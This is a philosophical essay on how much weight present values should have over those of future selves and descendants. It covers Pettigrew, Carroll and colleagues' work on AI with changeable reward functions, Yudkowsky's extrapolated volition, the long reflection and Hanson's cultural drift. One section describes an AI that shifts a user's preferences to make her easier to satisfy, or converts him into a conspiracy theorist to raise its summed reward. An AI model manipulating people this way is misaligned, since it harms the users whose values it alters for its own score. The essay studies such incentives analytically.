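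One of his examples is Aneri, who is choosing between joining the police and becoming a conservation officer. Her present values give police work a score of 3 and conservation 5. Conservation would leave her values unchanged, so it would still score 5 later. Police work would make her value conformity more, and she would then give police work 10. If she ignores her past selves, gives her present self weight *w* and gives her future self the rest, police work is worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*) and conservation is worth 5. She should join the police if *w* is less than 5/7.

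We can use the same rule, with invented numbers, to compare steering our descendants' values with letting them drift.

| Option | Score by present values | Score by the values of the people it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 10 | 8 |
| Drift | 2 | 9 |

Let *w* be the weight on present values, so that the later people's values get 1 − *w*. Then:

V(steering) = 10*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 + 2*w*

V(drift) = 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*

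Drift wins if 9 − 7*w* is greater than 8 + 2*w*, so *w* must be less than 1/9. Even a small weight on present values favours steering, because present people care a great deal which future comes about, while later people are almost equally happy with either.

The sum doesn't determine *w*, which can range from 1, if only present values count, to 0, if descendants should be the only judges. Pettigrew finds few rules that everyone must follow in setting the weights, and says these are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones.

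Pettigrew does give an example in which it would be a mistake to ignore present preferences. Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who won't face that risk. Whichever child she has, she will love them and be glad she didn't have the other. Her later selves are equally satisfied either way, so if only they counted, she might as well conceive now. He thinks she should wait, because her present preference breaks the tie.

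Pettigrew argues that people can also owe consideration to their past selves who made sacrifices for them. He compares this to a woman whose grandmother gave up a great deal for her education and hoped she would go to university. He thinks it reasonable for the woman to give those hopes some weight after her grandmother's death. If this extends to generations, descendants who inherit a stable climate because we made sacrifices might owe our values some consideration when they make their own choices, though this would not entitle us to choose for them.

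### Each option brings its own judges

The 8 and the 9 in the table come from different people, because steering and drift produce different populations. Each population likes its own world, and neither judges both futures. An option can therefore score well by producing lenient judges instead of a better world. This didn't matter much for Aneri, who might reasonably care about being happy in her job whichever person she became.

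Suppose we add a future of Pebblesorters, who love their heaps of pebbles. They rate their world 10 and present people rate it 1, so its value is *w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 9*w*. This future beats drift when *w* is below 1/2 and steering when *w* is below 2/11. Drift now never ranks first, because it beats steering only when *w* is below 1/9, where the Pebblesorters' future beats both. Someone who wanted to leave the future to its inhabitants would therefore have to prefer inhabitants made easy to please.

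Pettigrew accepts something like this where only taste is involved. He imagines two set menus. The first gives you a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, then serves you the sorbet. The second gives you a pill that makes you hate both, though chocolate slightly less, then serves you the chocolate. You would prefer chocolate after either pill, but he says you should obviously take the first menu. He is right about dessert, but it is much less obvious that we should improve the future by changing people until they love whatever they will get.

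Asking people afterwards whether they approve has the same weakness. In a later paper, Pettigrew discusses nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that make people more likely to pick a particular option. One test of a nudge is whether the people nudged later approve of it. But if the nudge led them into an experience that changed their values, they may approve only because of that change. Beings generally endorse the values they were given, so if the people an option produces rate it highly, that is weak evidence that it was the right option.

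One response is to ask each population to score every future, including those in which it would never exist. Steered people might give drift a 3, and drifted people might give steering a 4. But these scores mostly reflect each population's preference for its own world, which we already knew about, and we would still have to decide how much each population's scores should count. Bykvist's principle would also exclude these scores, because they concern lives that the judges never lead.

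### Comparing the scales

The sum works only if a score of 9 from one population means the same as a score of 9 from another. The standard way to measure how strongly one person wants something is to compare it with gambles between their worst outcome, scored 0, and their best, scored 1. If they consider a quiet weekend exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the weekend scores 0.7.

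The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, though. Using 0 and 100 instead would describe the same person equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same weather. So doubling all the scores of drift's people changes none of their preferences. But it turns their 9 into an 18, and drift then wins whenever *w* is below 5/9 instead of 1/9. The answer depends on the choice of units, and no fact about anyone's mind determines that choice.

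One method is to score everyone's worst outcome as 0 and everyone's best as 1. Pettigrew objects that if a man kept imagining worse tortures, his score for a lemon ice cream would keep rising, because each new worst outcome would raise the score of everything above it. The economist John Harsanyi proposed another method, in which one person imagines being each of the others and compares being Ben with one outcome to being Camille with another. Pettigrew doubts that people can reliably make such comparisons even for their own future selves, if those selves will be very different.

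He thinks that a related method can work between the selves of one person. It is harder to see how any method would work for remote descendants. To compare two scales, we need some outcomes that both parties care about equally. We and the Pebblesorters might both hate being burned, which would give us one fixed point, but two scales can agree at one point and differ everywhere else. It is also hard to think of anything that matters to us exactly as much as a correct heap matters to them.

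### Weighting by headcount

Giving every person the same weight may seem the fairest way to set *w*, but present values would then get less than 1/9 of the weight if more than 64 billion people came after the eight billion alive now. In the original example, the weighting would then favor drift. Over a million years, present values would count for almost nothing.

This might be acceptable if the number of later people were fixed, but it depends on which option is chosen. Suppose that steering leads to 80 billion later people who give their world a score of 8. People alive today give it 10, so the average is about 8.2. Now suppose someone proposes creating a trillion simple beings instead, each of whom needs only one pebble to be perfectly content and gives the world 10. Even if everybody alive today gave this plan 0, its average would be about 9.9.

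Adding up the scores instead of averaging them makes the problem worse, because the beings no longer need to be very satisfied. Steering's total is 720 billion, while a trillion beings who each gave their world a score of 1 would total 1,000 billion. Whoever could make contented beings with the fewest resources would in effect decide what the future contained.

Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves with whom the present self has more in common, including shared values. One of his arguments uses the example of Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving 10% of his pension to charity but knows that by the time he retires he will want to keep it for his children. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit himself. If the older Fernando's weight fell only with distance in time, a strong enough desire to keep the money could still outweigh the case for committing. Reducing his weight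 further as his values move away from the younger Fernando's makes the strength of that desire count for less.

The same rule would keep a trillion pebble-lovers from dominating the sum, but it would also favour steering before anyone had argued for it. If we gave the people who would live under steering a weight of one half because they resembled us, and those who would live under drift only one tenth because they didn't, steering would score 9 and drift 2.7. Someone who had made the charge of parochialism would say that we had written our bias into the weights. Fernando can answer that the pension is his, but we can't say that the year 3000 is ours.

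### Reward functions that an AI can change

Engineers face a version of this problem when they build AI systems to satisfy people whose preferences the systems can influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. Her case closely resembles the nobleman's, except that the assistant may have eased her worries about her health in the intervening months because that made her easier to satisfy.

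The standard model of such a system contains possible states of the world, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and one fixed reward function for scoring what happens. Carroll and colleagues add a set of possible mental states for the person, each with its own reward function, so an action can change the person as well as the world. They call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

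In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores +100. If the AI adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, the total is zero after two steps and positive after three, so it converts him. Carroll and colleagues admit that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. The two Russian landowners raise the same difficulty, since the scores could be the same whether a man has been corrupted or has learned something.

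They compare eight standards for what the AI should aim at, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Standard | Whose reward function judges | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Often rewards changing people to raise later scores |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier self's objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early values or make the later person miserable |
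| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves their natural development alone | May leave the AI with almost nothing to do |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick manipulation, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | One that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
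| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, each with a veto | Often permits only inaction |

The standards differ mainly in which self has authority and in whether an AI may change people at all. In the steering example, steering beats drift by 10 to 2 under the initial standard, but drift beats steering by 9 to 8 under the final standard. The privileged standard might rely on an idealized judge, but somebody would still have to describe that judge.

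Carroll and colleagues devised a rule called ParetoUD. It permits the AI to act only if every self the person could become would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. Among the options that pass, the AI must choose one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. The rule is attractive for a chatbot because people can choose not to build one. Applied to generations, it would give a veto to every population that might exist. If doing nothing means letting values drift, the rule would forbid steering whenever the people produced by drift would prefer their own world, however much present people disliked it. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a generation that has to bring up children.

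### One life and many generations

Carroll and colleagues think their model could also describe a society whose values change. Parfit makes the reverse comparison, likening future selves to other people. He says that a boy who takes up smoking may care as little about his older self, who will suffer for it, as he does about strangers, and that future selves, like future generations, "have no vote". This is a reason to treat our future selves with the care we owe to other people, but it doesn't follow that we may treat other people as if they were our future selves.

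A person can accept a hard year of training for a better job because the same person gets the job. Parfit asks whether it matters if a hardship imposed on a child will benefit that child later in life or his younger brother. Most people think it matters a lot. Parfit thinks the difference is less deep than it seems, because a child and the adult he becomes may have little in common, but he accepts that mankind is not a single super-organism. In the steering example, the sum can cancel a loss to people alive now with a gain for people in a thousand years, though nobody experiences both.

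The Russian will also reach middle age whether or not he signs the document. If he loses an estate because of it, he can complain to his wife that he is worse off. Most of the people whom steering produces could make no such complaint, because they would not have existed without it. This is the non-identity problem, and it makes steering harder to assess as a matter of prudence, because no single person's life goes better or worse depending on the choice.

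Connectedness is also a poor guide to weighting values over long periods. Fernando shares many memories and some values with his retired self. We may share almost nothing with people a thousand years from now, so weights based on connectedness would fall close to zero. Giving little weight to a Pebblesorter's opinion that heaps are what matter may be tolerable, but discounting her pain in the same way would be monstrous. Pettigrew's utilities cover everything a person values, so a single weight would apply to both. Anyone who uses the sum for distant generations needs to separate what is good for people from what they think the world should contain.

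The nobleman also had a wife who knew him at both ages. She could talk to him and judge whether he had become greedy or had discovered that the peasants would lose the land to moneylenders within a year. If she decided that the young man had been mistaken, she could break her promise. A generation that binds its descendants leaves behind nobody who remembers what it was trying to protect, so it has to rely on institutions or machines. A machine built to enforce commitments without exception would hold a reactionary landowner to his document as firmly as it would hold a socialist to his.

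## Extrapolated volition and the long reflection

A machine that enforced the Russian nobleman's document would follow what he wrote as a young man, including his mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that anyone able to build an extremely powerful AI should instead have it predict what human beings would want if they knew more and thought better, and act only where those wishes agreed. Its builders could then leave the question of which values their descendants should hold to humanity's better judgment.

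Yudkowsky starts with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says that his "volition" is for box B, since he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was. Someone who gave Fred box A would be doing what he asked but not helping him.

The boxes are easy because knowing where the diamond is would hardly change Fred. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want an AI to do. Fred would need years of education to answer, and by the end he might have rejected many of his people's beliefs. But even now, he has wishes that count against turning the solar system into paperclips, though he doesn't know what either is.

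### How the extrapolation works

The AI would start from the minds of all living humans and predict how they would change "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Fred's boxes are an example of knowing more. An example of thinking faster is a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way if he thought for another week.

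The third change is less straightforward. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is protecting other people. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to hate nobody. The AI would predict that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it would not count Steve's death among the things Fred wants. Yudkowsky adds that people should have "grown up farther together", meaning that the AI should predict how they would influence one another rather than what each would think alone in a padded cell.

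Yudkowsky suggests three measures of how reliable these predictions would be. "Spread" is high when a person's wishes could develop in many directions. "Muddle" is high when the person would complain whatever happened, like someone who stops wanting a banana once he has it. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person as they are today, and it ranges from wishes they would readily agree with to wishes they would find incomprehensible.

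The AI would then look for agreement, giving more weight to strong, clear wishes. Such a wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

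Where people's wishes conflict, the AI would mostly leave things alone. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account, supposes that nearly everyone would object to being turned into paperclips by an AI but that they would never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the first and let people choose their own toppings. If it found no agreement about anything, it should shut down safely instead of guessing.

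Yudkowsky expects more agreement than today's quarrels suggest. He says the wishes of two groups that hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. But people can love everyone and still want incompatible things for them, as when a missionary wants to save all souls and a libertarian wants missionaries to leave people alone.

Bargaining over the remaining conflicts can also go badly wrong. In a model that Bostrom proposed, delegates for different views negotiate, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Arbital reports a criticism by Thomas Cederborg that Yudkowsky accepted in 2023. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the others' heaven would be good. If heaven scores 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01,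 to the other 99%. They would prefer an empty universe, which scores 0, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for doing no harm.

Yudkowsky intended the first version of the process mainly to determine what should replace it, which might be a constitution, a different AI or no AI at all. He declined to write a list of inalienable rights into the process because he thought that if he wrote ten, he would get at least three wrong.

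### Why everyone alive gets a say

The simplest reason for including everyone is that programmers have no special claim to decide for others. They might also be badly wrong. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who tell a powerful AI to arrange as many glorious deaths in battle as possible. Even without knowing any modern ethics, they could have done better by telling it to find out what they would want if they learned more and considered more arguments.

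Yudkowsky tests his proposal by imagining that al-Qaeda programmers are building the AI and are sincerely afraid of ruining the future. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew in their position. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, and they wouldn't want him to consult only Americans. They might instead tell him to include everybody and to extrapolate far enough for people to correct their deepest errors. Yudkowsky tries to follow the advice that he and they could both give. Such a rule would also give outsiders less reason to fight over who builds the AI.

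Yudkowsky has another reason for preferring a collective process to one that grants each person's wishes separately. People deciding together could later choose to give every individual a private domain. If the AI began with private domains, nobody would have the authority to change the rules between them, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. But a majority could use the collective process to impose its will on a minority, and he admits that nothing in the design rules that out.

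The builders would then have to decide whether to look at the result before letting the AI act on it. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines Americans in 1800 seeing the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He thinks something in humanity's future is certain to horrify us, however well things go. Looking could reveal a disastrous error in the machine, but if the builders cancelled whatever horrified them, they would be holding their descendants to present values.

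His tentative answer is a Last Judge, a single broad-minded person who would examine the result and answer only yes or no. Programmers could stop the process but not steer it, which removes the temptation to adjust the future until it suits them. But the proposal doesn't give the judge a way to distinguish a good future that shocks him from a bad one. A typical American of 1800, given the same veto over today's world, would probably have used it.

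### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952, the philosopher Roderick Firth described an idealized judge, whom he called an ideal observer. On his account, calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, roughly with approval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can imagine all of them vividly. He is consistent and impartial, has no feelings for particular people or things, and is otherwise a normal human being. No such observer has to exist for the account to work, just as a physicist can say how a perfectly smooth surface would behave even if there are none.

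Firth's observer would not favour his own child, whereas Yudkowsky's process would keep a mother's love for her son unless she would want to lose it. Firth's observer is therefore better suited to judging fairly between families, but less useful for working out what any mother wants.

The two accounts also have different purposes. Firth was explaining what moral statements mean. In 2004 Yudkowsky was choosing a task for a machine, and he said its conclusions would have no moral authority and that he would feel no duty to adopt them. Arbital goes further and equates what a person means by "right" with what that person's own extrapolated volition would favour.

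Firth's theory gives one answer only if all ideal observers would react alike. But even if an ancient Greek and a modern Dane had the same facts and no personal stake, they might react differently to a death in battle, and each would be normal for his own society. If we also allowed observers who began as Pebblesorters, some might see nothing missing from a world without music. Requiring the observer to be human avoids that result by deciding in advance whose reactions count.

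### Different ways of reflecting

Yudkowsky starts from actual people, so he has to say which changes would improve them and which would replace them with somebody else. Carlsmith shows how hard this is by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, computing something no human could understand. When asked whether that world is conscious, the being says the closest short answer is no. He warns that choosing a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a dreadful mistake.

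Carlsmith can't tell whether his enormous idealized self has seen something precious or just become alien. A moral realist can at least say that either Carlsmith or his idealized self is closer to the truth. An anti-realist who says that the idealized self's values determine what is good for Carlsmith has no further standard for checking them.

The kind and order of a person's experiences may also affect where reflection leads. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors in logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do this to her. If ideal reflection includes reading the novel, she becomes an egoist and is glad she read it. Leaving the novel out requires someone to decide which true and logical books are too dangerous for an ideal reader.

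A person could choose a procedure for reflection using her present preferences, but she may be torn about how to reflect, and those preferences would escape the scrutiny that her other beliefs face. Letting her idealized self choose is no better, because someone whom a sect had brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky avoids this circularity with a gradual process that starts with a person's present idea of wisdom, lets a slightly wiser version of the person revise it, and repeats. He compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills. But two people who start with different ideas of wisdom may end up with different values, and so may the same person if an early step goes differently.

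Carlsmith also finds that he can always imagine a better procedure, so any stopping point seems arbitrary. He could have ten copies of himself think for a thousand years while another ten check every step, but he wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies and a billion years instead.

He still sees some use in reflection. His possible idealized selves might disagree about a lot but all agree that he shouldn't devote his life to eating bricks or torturing cats. He suggests treating these selves as advisers. If one turned out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, he could refuse to follow that self.

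This seems a reasonable way for one person to use reflection, but it gives up the hope that an idealized judge could settle disputes between people, because each side can choose which advisers to trust. A reader of Carlsmith's essay adds that some people risk more than others by deferring to reflection. Someone with no firm views about the good has little to lose, while an Amish father would risk the faith he has built his life around.

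### Trusting only one's present self

In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith considers what follows if small differences in values matter as much as Yudkowsky sometimes suggests. Yudkowsky argues that human value is fragile, so a future that lacked one part of it could be worth almost nothing. Without boredom, for example, people might repeat a single excellent experience forever. An AI with nearly the right values and unlimited power could therefore produce a future hardly better than one full of paperclips.

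Carlsmith says that some of his friends would be content with endless repetition, or with bliss inside machines that cut them off from reality. If such differences in values are fatal in an AI, they should be fatal in his friends too. He also quotes Alexander's observation that moral theories agree about ordinary cases and disagree about extreme ones. For example, utilitarians and religious believers both favour giving to charity, but with unlimited resources, someone following a simple utilitarianism might fill the universe with rats on heroin, while someone following a religious morality might have people sing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

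Anyone who took this fear far enough would trust no other human being with the future. She could not trust herself for long either, because tomorrow she might read a book or fall in love and come to care about slightly different things. Unlike the nobleman, who distrusted the man he would be in middle age, she would have to distrust herself even a moment later. She would consider only her present self fit to rule, and her values would have changed by the time she seized power.

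Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. It depends on assuming that one agent will arrange the whole universe to suit a single set of values, that even tiny errors in those values would be ruinous, and that reflection would do little to bring people's values closer together. Carlsmith doubts each of these to some extent. He thinks a great many people, if given total power, would still create a far better future than one full of paperclips. He also thinks much of the danger comes from anyone having such power. People have never shared exactly the same goals, and they live together partly because nobody can force everyone else to serve theirs.

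A commenter on the essay objects to a stronger claim, that each powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. If that were true, ordinary population growth would be bad for us, yet few people would be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants instead of eight billion. This is a good reply to someone who mainly wants a comfortable life, but it is less convincing for someone with plans for distant galaxies, which newcomers might want to use differently. The commenter also grants that things could go badly if the newcomers were warlike or allied against humans.

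### Who belongs in the starting set

Extrapolated volition requires people to trust one another's better judgment, so it matters a great deal whose judgment it includes. Arbital would start with all humans alive at the time and leave out other mammals. We might be wrong about how much animals matter, and animals' extrapolated wishes might be very strange. If people would care about animals after enough thought, people's extrapolated wishes will protect them. Even a small minority who cared strongly could decide the outcome if nobody else gained much from hurting animals.

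Arbital admits that the programmers could use the same argument to include only themselves, since they would presumably discover on reflection if it were right to consult everyone else. Its reply is mainly political. Other living people can support the project, oppose it or get angry, and "everyone alive" is an obvious place for them to agree to draw the line. The dead can't object, so Arbital lets the living decide whether to include them.

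This is a practical reason for the boundary, but it makes a person's inclusion depend partly on their ability to cause trouble. Arbital doesn't apply it consistently. It also includes infants and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI, because ignoring powerless people would be unkind and because they will live in the resulting future. Both reasons also apply to a child who will be born next year.

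One commenter lists other starting sets of people that someone might sincerely defend. A rich woman might want to weight people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might include everyone who has ever lived. The dead outnumber the living by more than ten to one, so people from societies like Aristotle's would have most of the say, though some of them might change their minds about slavery. A mother of many children might include future generations. But who will exist depends on what the AI does, so future people's wishes can't be part of its starting point unless somebody first chooses which future they will come from.

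The phrase "existing humans" would also need revising if emulations already existed. An em has a human mind, will live in the future that the AI shapes, and can object if ignored, so each of Arbital's reasons for including living people applies to ems. AIs that were not copied from humans could also object and would have to live with the result, though their extrapolated wishes might be as strange as those of the mammals.

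Deciding how much weight to give each em is harder than deciding whether to include ems at all. If each copy had equal weight, people could decide the result by mass-producing copies, as they could in an ordinary election. Giving each original person one share would prevent this, but then thousands of copies who had led separate lives for a century would have to split a single share. Newly built AIs would get no share under this rule, because they aren't copies of any person.

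Leaving out all artificial people could be worse still. Arbital raises the concern that 90% of people might want, even on reflection, a world where they could own artificial people as slaves. It suggests using the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors to accept or reject humanity's verdict as a whole. If they rejected it, the AI would recalculate without the parts of people's thinking that would ignore everyone else's welfare if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected that result too, the AI would shut down. This would protect artificial people only if the contributors cared about them. If artificial people already existed, including them would let them defend themselves.

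Yudkowsky would let the first set of people decide whom to admit next, and he mentions chimpanzees as possible candidates. An electorate can enlarge itself, as Swiss men did in 1971 when they voted to let women vote in national elections. But they had voted against it in 1959, and until 1971 Swiss women had to live under laws they had no vote on. An AI that acted on its first answer might leave the people it excluded with no second chance.

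### Waiting before deciding

MacAskill and Ord have proposed that humanity do its own reflecting. In a passage from *The Precipice* quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord supposes that we have achieved "existential security", a very low risk of destroying ourselves or our long-term potential. We could then take our time considering which futures would be best before committing to any of them. He calls this the Long Reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* gives a version from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre formerly based at Oxford, in which people might spend tens of thousands of years on the task before an irreversible step such as spreading to the stars. MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

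Even a very long wait could be a small loss if the future is much longer. Suppose civilization could last a billion years, and that each year of a good future has the same value while a bad future is worth nothing. A delay of 10,000 years would use up one part in 100,000 of that time. If reflection raised the chance of a good future from 50% to 51%, the gain would be nearly 2,000 times the loss from waiting.

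But the main risk may be that the reflection never ends. If we count a permanent standstill as worthless, a 2% chance of one would reduce the 51% to slightly less than 50%, erasing the whole gain. The reflection could also harm people alive during it, which hardly affects this calculation. Someone who dies waiting for a forbidden technology, for example, would not benefit from a better future over the next billion years.

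Hanson's *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021) argues that such a standstill is a real danger. Hanson observes that many small choices by people who influence one another can add up within a few decades to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic requires control over a few dangerous things, but to prevent all such gradual changes for centuries, a government would have to control far more of ordinary life, everywhere in the world. People would grow used to this, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group that liked things as they were could keep it going forever.

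One reader gave the example of ageing. It is hard to imagine a society that funds Alzheimer's research but bans life extension beyond 120 years until philosophers have decided whether it would be good.

A defender replied that Hanson had made the proposal stricter than necessary, and that people could make many changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as they protected honest inquiry and ruled out changes that were irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that, with enough effort, people might be able to reverse anything except extinction. If he is right, the looser rule would permit almost everything, including an em economy that transformed the population in a few years. Restricting only a few things, such as settling other galaxies and copying minds, would be more plausible, but someone would have to choose those restrictions and enforce them.

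Another reader said even an eternal reflection would be better than extinction or the drift of an unrestrained em economy. Hanson said he would prefer an unconstrained Age of Em to an eternal reflection.

Reflection might also go worse if the rest of society changed little. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. The history of slavery gives this some support. Most ancient Greeks could not see how a society might manage without slaves, and visiting one that did might have helped them more than further discussion among themselves. A civilization that forbade large experiments would have to judge many ways of life from descriptions alone.

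*What is the "long reflection"?* reports another criticism, that people could hardly achieve existential security without first making the large, irreversible decisions about space, global government and human enhancement that they were supposed to postpone. If a world government had to decide, before the reflection could begin, who may leave the solar system, its designers would have more influence than the philosophers who came afterwards.

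### Whether people would come to agree

Reflection would be most useful if it led people to similar conclusions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue against expecting this. People with different moral views now agree on the value of health and wealth, but partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Two people who start at the same spot and walk in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, and people may agree today only because their views have not yet had much chance to diverge.

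Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. If anti-realism is true, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why different people should give exactly the same answers. If realism is true, people might find the correct view alien. They might learn it and not act on it, or avoid learning it because they knew it would change what they wanted. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that superintelligent advisers would fix this, since people may choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do.

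This argument is most worrying for someone who thinks, as the Forethought essay assumes, that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible. Someone who would be happy with many different futures can accept much more disagreement. She may not mind which experiences the utilitarians finally choose, as long as people in her part of the universe are free and well.

MacAskill still became more optimistic as he thought about these questions. He had written in *What We Owe the Future* that, if humanity survived, the future's expected value was less than 1% of what it could be. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%. One reason for hope is that people who disagree can trade. For example, most people could keep the Milky Way while a few total utilitarians took the other galaxies, much as in *Stratified Utopia*. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this could work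 even if perhaps only one person in a million came to hold the correct view and wanted to act on it.

Trade might help people who disagree about AI successors. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts the "humanity forever" view that great futures must have recognizably human values with Faggella's hope for a worthy successor, and suggests that the two sides might find a compromise. Compromise would be harder if each side wanted all the galaxies, or if one saw the other's existence as a catastrophe.

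If trade is the best hope, the purpose of a long reflection is less to bring everyone to the same conclusion than to ensure that people with unusual views keep enough freedom and resources to bargain. A reflection that produced excellent philosophy but left one group owning everything would have failed, unless that group happened to be right.

### Gardeners and architects

Neither extrapolated volition nor the long reflection begins with a picture of the best future, so both seem closer to the gardeners than to the architects in the forum essay on intergenerational meddling. As Yudkowsky says of his own proposal, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," so keeping options open is also a form of steering, even though it can look like a way to avoid it.

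A gardener also can't keep every option open. She can't grow both an oak and a bed of sunflowers in the same sunny corner, and if she waits several years to choose, brambles will take it over. Similarly, letting people copy themselves freely could rule out a world in which ordinary humans do most of the work. Forbidding it would deny the em era to everyone who wanted it, perhaps for thousands of years. Every upbringing closes some of a child's options too, but children at least grow up and leave home.

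A long reflection would influence values more directly too. It would reward patience and a willingness to treat one's deepest commitments as open questions. People who believed that God had already answered those questions might live for centuries under rules based on the assumption that they were still open. If the reflection lasted 10,000 years, its last generation would have grown up in a culture devoted to deliberation and would probably approve of the reflection, but we could learn little from that approval.

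Keeping options open is a form of steering, but it can be much gentler than choosing later people's values for them, especially if those people can end it. They could then undo what they inherit, whereas Lewis's Conditioners would leave nobody able to object.

That would require a rule for ending the reflection, and any such rule involves a compromise. Suppose people had to vote every 50 years to renew a ban on settling other galaxies. Even if each vote had a 99% chance of renewing the ban, it would have only about a 13% chance of surviving all 200 votes over 10,000 years. Requiring a large majority to lift the ban would make it last longer, but it would also let a minority keep it in force after most people wanted it lifted.

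## Hanson's proposal to steer culture

In *The End Of Culture*, posted on Overcoming Bias around July 23, 2026, Hanson proposes to "replace accidental variation and selection of culture with deliberate steering." He has come to fear that modern civilization will decline unless people learn to direct how its values change. Yet he earlier told Grace that our descendants should be free to choose what they become, and he rejected the long reflection partly because enforcing it would require a government to control so much of ordinary life.

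Hanson calls the problem cultural drift. He calls a culture adaptive if its habits help it last and leave successors. A culture drifts when selection is too weak to keep its shared norms adaptive. Cultural drift is narrower than value drift. The ems' love of work would be a drastic change in values but not cultural drift, because competition would favour it.

### Four conditions that have worsened

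Hanson came to the problem through birth rates. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview with a writer called Ivan, he explains that standard growth models imply that innovation stops if the population keeps falling. He then asked why people were having fewer children, and found about half a dozen cultural trends that all reduced births. For example, people now expect parents to start later and to give each child a great deal of attention. He wanted to know why so many norms would go wrong at once.

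Hanson's argument depends on the difference between habits people can change alone and habits they can't. An engineer can try a new tool, and her colleagues will copy her if it works. But if her company requires everyone to document their work in a certain format, she can't change that alone, and a bad rule may last until the company loses business to firms with better rules. Hanson thinks norms about marriage, schooling and government are like the company's rule. In his view, they improve mainly when whole cultures compete, so rapid innovation in technology doesn't show that a culture's norms are sound.

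Hanson compares adapting to keeping a car on a winding road, which gets harder if the driver speeds up or can't see well. On his account, conditions for adapting were good in 1700, when most people lived in one of hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand members. States then merged these cultures into a hundred or two hundred nations, often by force, and over the last century the world's elites have come to share most of their norms. Hanson considers the differences people are proud of, such as foods and holidays, to be shallow, like those between Star Trek fans and Star Wars fans, who may argue but live in much the same way and will prosper or decline together.

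Selection has also weakened. A village that took up a harmful marriage custom in 1700 was already close to famine, and its neighbours might soon absorb it. Today's few large cultures are rich, healthy and mostly at peace, so they can make mistakes for a long time without dying out. Differences in birth rates still favour some cultures over others, but they take centuries to have much effect.

Meanwhile, the economy has sped up since 1700, as Hanson also stressed in his debates about AI, which leaves norms far less time to adjust. Cultures also change more from within. Peasants mostly tried to do what their parents had done, but since about 1900 artists, intellectuals and activists have set out to change their culture, and high schools and colleges have given young people a place to start their own movements. Hanson thinks these movements pay little attention to whether a change will help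 their society last.

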